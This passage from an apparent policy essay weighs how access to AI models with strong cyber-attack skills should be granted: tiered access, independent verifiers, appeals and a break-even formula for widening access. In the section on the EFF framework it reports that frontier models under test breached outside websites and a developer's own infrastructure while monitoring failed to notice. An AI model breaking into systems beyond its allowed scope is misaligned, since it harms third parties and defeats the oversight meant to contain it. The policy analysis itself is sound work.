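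Goldwasser's position seems stronger unless the weaknesses are much worse than the government and the companies have admitted. If the weaknesses pose no immediate threat, defenders gain more from knowing early what will fail than they lose from the risk of theft, and the companies can reduce that risk by guarding the results. However, outsiders cannot check how serious the weaknesses are, because they do not know which systems are affected.

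Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, blamed this silence for an expensive panic. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply after the announcement. He wanted the government to brief independent cryptographers, let them speak, and make NIST its public voice instead of the NSA. He also argued that officials' process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for spying is biased. Under his proposal, at most a few dozen more people would know about a flaw, and they could tell a bank whether its worries were justified.

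Anthropic had shown that something like this can work. In July it published two other findings, an attack that weakened the proposed post-quantum signature scheme HAWK and a better attack on a reduced version of the AES cipher. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explained that neither affected a system in use. In November Anthropic privately showed several cryptographers more sensitive results about lattices, the mathematics behind some post-quantum methods, before publishing them on the 30th. A new panel of experts, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, released its assessment the same day and found no practical break in the deployed standards.

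Even here, announcing the panel before it had anything to say fed rumours of a catastrophe, as Knodel (2026) pointed out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to*. But the rumours about lattices ended within days because specialists could read the papers, whereas nobody outside the chosen group can read the withheld findings.

Those outside the group, such as a hospital's suppliers, can move to post-quantum methods without learning which older method is weak, so exclusion harms them less than it harmed Joyent in 2018. But they still have to replace everything at once or guess what to replace first. Anthropic and OpenAI know which method is weak, and they have brought their own migration forward by years to the first half of 2027, with critical systems due to finish sooner.

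### Leaks, exclusion and correction

Shorter lists have not obviously leaked less than MAPP's much longer one. Through MAPP, Microsoft has given dozens of companies details of flaws before roughly 200 monthly updates, and it has confirmed one leak. There may have been more, since a careful spy would pass on a secret without publishing it. Intel's Meltdown embargo ended early because the repair work was visible, although no insider is known to have talked. Outsiders reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview on launch day. The companies and the NSA kept the cryptography findings quiet for months, but reporters had the outline by early December.

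These cases are too few and too different to give a leak rate for either principle. They suggest that being able to trace a leak matters as much as how many people are told. Microsoft could expel a member in 2012 because the leaked file contained identifying information. It could prove nothing in 2021 or 2025, when its only evidence was resemblance and timing. A model developer that keeps records of use is better placed to trace a leak.

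Exclusion looks worse under central selection. Intel left out CERT/CC, whose purpose was to help, and a cloud provider that had the same problem as its larger competitors. Neither had a rule it could have cited beforehand to ask for inclusion. MAPP also excludes most defenders, but a security firm can read its criteria, and members have to pass the benefit on to their customers.

The clearest advantage of a standing membership is that it can be corrected. Intel's list ended the day the flaws became public, so when senators complained six months later, it was too late to change it. Microsoft has expelled one company and changed what a whole class of members receives while continuing to supply the rest, though it acted slowly and was the sole judge. A Chinese firm that loses its early notice has no one else to ask, and neither would a cryptographer who failed to get a clearance from the NSA's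 side of the arrangement now under discussion.

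## Proposals for dividing the decision, and a way to weigh them

When OpenAI or Anthropic turns down a defender, only that company can reconsider. CEPA's *What’s the Best Way to Defend Against AI Hacking?* observed that Anthropic was in practice behaving like a regulator, since it set the terms of disclosure, access and deployment. But most regulators answer to legislatures, which write their rules, and to courts, which hear complaints about them. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would give other bodies a part in the developer's decisions.

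### A regulator like a medicines agency

Yoshua Bengio, who objected in April to private companies making these choices, wants a regulator similar to the US Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether a company may sell a medicine. According to Nolan, he also wants governments to set clearer obligations for developers to prevent their models from harming critical infrastructure abroad. Attackers can aim a model at any country, so he thinks oversight must be international and include an agreement with China.

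The comparison with medicines leaves open who would decide on individual users. The FDA approves a drug for particular uses and can withdraw approval, but doctors choose the patients, and other bodies license the doctors. An AI agency modeled on the FDA would decide which security skills to restrict and what evidence users must show, while separate verifiers would handle the applications. An agency could also keep its own list of users, which would be central selection by a government. In either case, the law creating the agency could require it to give reasons for its decisions and let refused defenders go to court. Anthropic asked for something close to this after the June export-control order.

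An international body would most help countries that have had to negotiate for access one at a time. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that by June, the EU had said Anthropic offered it Mythos after talks, and OpenAI had decided to give the European Commission access to its cyber model. Anthropic had also reportedly agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, but the rest of the world had no access.

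An agency also has to test a model before it can write sensible rules for it. Daniel Privitera, founder of the Berlin non-profit KIRA, told Politico that Europe had no plan for securing access to frontier AI, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe’s AI safety apparatus*. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes between access for governments that assess a model, for independent evaluators, and for defenders. A country could therefore gain the right to examine a model without its defenders, such as hospitals, getting access to it.

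The proposal's main weakness is that governments could take years to agree on an international agency, while open-weight models catch up in months. Bengio warned that users can strip the safeguards from such models. An agency could forbid a developer to publish one only if the developer's government accepted the agency's authority. The plan therefore depends most on the agreement with China, which is also the hardest part to achieve.

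### Differential access

In May 2025, almost a year before Glasswing, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) proposed a more detailed scheme. It coined the term "differential access" for shaping who can use AI with advanced cyber skills so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* describes the scheme as guidance for developers, and governments can support it by evaluating the models.

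The developer first rates a model's cyber skill from 0 (none) to 6 (that of a well-resourced state), using the model's highest score in any area. It then rates defenders by how securely and competently they could use the model and by how much others depend on them. It promotes weak models to nearly everyone and releases stronger ones in tiers. For example, an operating-system maker might get the full model, while a security researcher might get help proving that a flaw is real but no plan for an attack. The developer withholds the most dangerous models by default, with exceptions for a few defenders.

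The scheme therefore comes close to distributed verification for moderately dangerous skills and uses central selection for the most dangerous ones. The developer sets the criteria throughout, but IAPS suggested that a third party, such as a body that accredits individual experts, could handle applications, partly because a developer has a conflict of interest when the applicant is a competitor. Approval could lapse after a set period or when the defender finishes a job. The procedure runs from application through background checks to secure login and has no stage at which a refused applicant can object.

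IAPS also suggested a way to use models that are too dangerous to share. The operator, perhaps a government, would keep the model and use it to simulate a hostile state's attack on other organisations' systems. A utility could then learn its weaknesses without having an account that someone might steal.

Ee and Kraprayoon returned to the idea in *Beyond Glasswing* (2026), after both companies had tried versions of it. They argued that restricting a model gains time but delays useful products, makes the developer's claims hard to check and divides defenders into those with access and those without. They also thought that neither company had a concrete plan for using access to improve defence where it was most needed. They want a government-backed programme that would pick the most exposed defenders, adapt models into tools for them and send engineers to help. One American programme is already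 investing more than $40 million in automatically finding and patching flaws for hospitals.

Their advice on whom to help first shows that a criterion such as "importance" still requires a lot of judgement. A developer could go by reach and start with cloud and security firms that have many customers, or go by consequences and start with power and water operators. A water plant that serves one town might rank high by consequences but very low by reach. Whoever sets the criteria has to choose between these approaches, and applicants should be able to read which one was chosen.

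*Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, by Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, called the companies' programmes important but limited in scope, and proposed a federal one. A federal programme would improve on them only if it published its criteria, which the White House has not done for its August framework. R Street's *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster, Not New* rejects tiered access as a strategy because defenders still have to find and patch flaws as they did before. That is true, but it matters who first gets a tool that finds flaws much faster.

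### OpenAI's blueprint and the EFF's framework

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a blueprint from October 2026, would spread responsibility beyond developers by having governments also require security measures from services that host models, companies that build products on them, and users. It proposes public institutions that can evaluate models before release and support independent assessments. It also proposes giving defenders advanced AI during a "defender's window", before offensive skills become widely available.

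Duties on hosts and product makers would matter for access because a check at OpenAI's own sign-up page does not stop someone from renting another customer's account. A host required to watch for resale could catch some of the cases the developer misses. But if governments only set security duties, the blueprint still leaves the choice of defenders largely to the company. In the August open letter that OpenAI published, the supporters asked governments to speed up the expansion of trusted-access programmes, which assumes that such programmes will remain the usual way to get access.

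The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, took up the subject because of the developers' own conduct. In *EFF’s AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, McKinney and Python (2026) wrote that some of the largest technology companies had tested frontier models on internet-connected systems without basic precautions. The tests led to breaches of numerous outside websites, including Hugging Face and an Australian healthcare system site. The developers detected most of these incidents only long afterwards because their monitoring was inadequate. OpenAI acknowledges in its blueprint that its models also compromised parts of the company's internal research infrastructure.

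The EFF's complaint is relevant to access because developers rely on monitoring to catch verified users who turn dishonest. A company that failed to notice its own model breaking into a website could also fail to notice a customer doing so. Containing a model during a test and judging an applicant are different jobs, so failure at one doesn't prove failure at the other. But the failure is still a good reason to have outsiders audit whoever runs an access programme, and to doubt that the developer should be the only judge of other organisations' security.

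### Independent verifiers and appeals

Some 2026 work on independent checking concerns AI systems rather than the people who want to use them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes licensed, expert-led bodies that test whether an AI system meets set criteria. Their findings would apply only to a defined service under stated conditions. The bodies would keep checking after deployment because earlier results become outdated as the system changes.

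Much of this design could also apply to applicants. For example, a licensed verifier might certify a hospital's security team to analyse malware on its own network for the next year, but not to write exploits or work for other organisations. Under *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), every use of a highly capable model would also be traceable to an accountable party, through identity checks, logs and the power to revoke access.

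If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all accepted the certificate, the hospital would apply once instead of three times, and could switch models during an emergency. But a fraudulent certificate would give access to all three services, and a mistaken refusal would shut the hospital out of all three unless it could go to another verifier. If applicants choose and pay their verifier, careless verifiers may attract the most business. A public authority would therefore have to license the verifiers, test them with false applications and withdraw the licences of those that fail.

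Aspen Digital, another think tank, models its "Responsible Advanced Access" proposal on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which researchers report flaws and companies get time to fix them. It argues that the most successful security processes are coordinated, orderly and transparent. Intel left CERT/CC out of the Meltdown embargo, which suggests that recognising a coordinator does little good unless developers must involve it.

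Appeals need to go to a different body from the one that refused access. That body could review evidence that officials or a developer cannot safely show the applicant, such as intelligence that a company is a front, and tell the applicant only the general reason for the refusal. The developer should be able to suspend an account immediately, since it is usually the first to see suspicious use. But it would have to justify the suspension within a day or two, and a hospital responding to a network intrusion would need an answer within hours.

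### A break-even calculation

A simple sum shows how good the checks have to be. Let m be the share of applicants who are malicious and d the share of those whom the checks stop. Let f be the share of legitimate applicants wrongly refused. Each legitimate user brings a benefit b, and each malicious user does added harm h, beyond what open-weight models already allow. Widening access pays if

(1 − m)(1 − f)b > m(1 − d)h

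The left side is the benefit from the defenders who get in, and the right side is the harm from the attackers who get in. As an invented example, suppose 10,000 people apply and 50 of them (0.5%) are malicious. If the checks stop 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuse 10% of the 9,950 legitimate ones, 8,955 defenders and 5 attackers get in. Widening access is then worthwhile unless one attacker does more harm than 1,791 defenders do good.

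| Invented case | Defenders admitted | Attackers admitted | Widening pays if h is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 0.5%, d = 90%, f = 10% | 8,955 | 5 | 1,791b |
| Weaker checks, d = 50% | 8,955 | 25 | about 358b |
| More malicious applicants, m = 5% | 8,550 | 50 | 171b |
| Two verifiers, approval from either is enough | about 9,850 | 9.5 on average | about 1,037b |
| Two verifiers, both must approve | about 8,060 | 0.5 on average | 16,119b |

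The result is very sensitive to m, which a developer can't observe directly. m is probably higher for more valuable models, because criminals have more reason to apply for a better attack tool. A developer that extrapolates from the applicants for its ordinary models may therefore underestimate m for its best one.

The last two rows assume that both verifiers are as good as the one in the first row and that their mistakes are independent, though in practice the same forged passport might fool both. Even on these generous assumptions, requiring both approvals, which gives the high figure in the last row, keeps out nine more attackers but also 1,791 more defenders than accepting either one. It is the better rule only if one attacker does more harm than 199 defenders do good. Developers could reasonably accept either approval for malware analysis and require both for writing exploits.

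The same calculation applies to appeals. In the first case, the checks wrongly refuse 995 defenders. An appeals body that admitted half of them would add about 498 defenders. If it also admitted one of the 45 refused attackers, appeals would still do more good than harm unless h exceeded about 498b. Appeals would probably help defenders with less added harm than loosening the checks for everyone, since the appeals body can spend more time on each case.

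### What the sum leaves out

The calculation treats every defender as equally useful, but a few protect far more people than the rest. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 large American firms that had early access to Mythos Preview mainly with Chinese firms that could not get it. The firms with access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, adding about 36 per firm each month. They fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, which suggests that large vendors can handle many more findings than the volunteer maintainers who asked Anthropic to slow down.

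The share of these firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%, but the number exploited did not change. If firms disclose more than twice as many flaws and attackers exploit the same number, the share must fall by more than half. The finding is reassuring about the danger of disclosing so many flaws at once, but it is weak evidence that attacks became rarer.

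Mosk also found that some of the benefit spread to firms that Anthropic had not selected. Independent researchers who had previously searched only the selected firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there once Glasswing began, but roughly 2.5 times as many in software from other companies. Equipping the largest vendors may therefore free skilled people to work on other companies' software. The study does not give a value for b. It counts disclosures and vendors' fixes, not patches that users installed, and the Chinese firms work under different disclosure rules.

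Suppose, again with invented figures, that 50 of the 8,955 defenders provide half of the total benefit. A developer can secure that half by giving those 50 access first. The benefit from admitting the other 8,905 is then only the remaining half, which has to outweigh the risk from the five attackers, so the break-even point for admitting them drops from 1,791b to about 896b.

Harm is even more uneven. Suppose 999 in 1,000 successful attackers each do harm worth 100b and the other one does harm worth 5 million b, perhaps by shutting down a national payment system. The average harm is then about 5,100b, which outweighs the benefit of widening access. But if only five attackers are admitted, the chance that none of them is catastrophic is about 99.5%. A developer could therefore widen access many times, see a clear benefit each time and still be taking a bad risk.

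For this reason, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* proposes a ceiling above which nobody should build or deploy a system under any access rules. A ceiling makes sense for a skill whose worst use would do intolerable harm, but it doesn't justify refusing access to every powerful tool. Refusal can also end in catastrophe, for example if a power company misses a flaw that the tool would have found.

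Finally, h falls as open-weight models improve, because it includes only harm that those models don't already make possible. It also depends on the attacker. According to CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, most assessments suggest that China already has comparable capabilities or will develop them in slightly less than a year. A Chinese state group may therefore gain less from a stolen account than a criminal gang would.

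For consistency, b should also count only what defenders gain beyond an open-weight model. b probably falls more slowly than h, because a criminal can run an unfamiliar model on rented computers and accept its mistakes, while a hospital needs staff, secure hardware and some assurance that the model is safe to use on patient systems.

### Selecting first and widening later

Together, these complications often favour starting with a short list. The most useful defenders are few, and the developer can find many of them without an application process. The added harm from misuse is greatest while no open-weight model has the same skill. The developer also knows least about its safeguards at the start, when a disastrous failure would be hardest to foresee.

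Let b and h now stand for benefit and harm per month, and suppose that h starts at 3,000b and falls by 500b each month, reaching zero in the seventh. Open-weight models have recently taken about that long to catch up. The developer can admit the 50 most useful defenders in the first month. The others, who bring only half of the benefit, are worth the added risk from the sixth month. If the developer had to admit all 8,955 defenders at once or none, opening access would be worth the risk from the fourth month.

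The short list has to stay secure for this to work. In the first month the 50 defenders bring benefits of about 4,478b. One leaked account would do 3,000b of harm, so the list would still be worthwhile after one leak but not after two. Attackers will also try harder to steal from 50 organisations that they know have the model. Outsiders reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview on launch day, so the calculation should include such leaks.

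Anthropic did something similar when it opened Mythos to applicants after six months of Glasswing. That order made sense for finding flaws in widely used software, but it makes less sense for defenders who need help with their own systems, as Hugging Face did in July. For incident response, which mostly benefits the victim, verification should start on the first day.

Starting with a list also stops making sense once an open-weight model can do the same work. But h does not always fall within months. For weaknesses in widely used encryption, how far that encryption has been replaced is a better guide to when access should widen than how far rival models have advanced.

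A temporary list with no end date can easily become permanent, because companies on it have a commercial reason to keep competitors out and the developer can always point to another risk. A developer launching a restricted model could commit to opening applications after six months or as soon as AISI finds that an open-weight model performs comparably, whichever comes first. A regulator could allow a delay if the developer published its reasons, and a defender left waiting could challenge those reasons before the appeals body.
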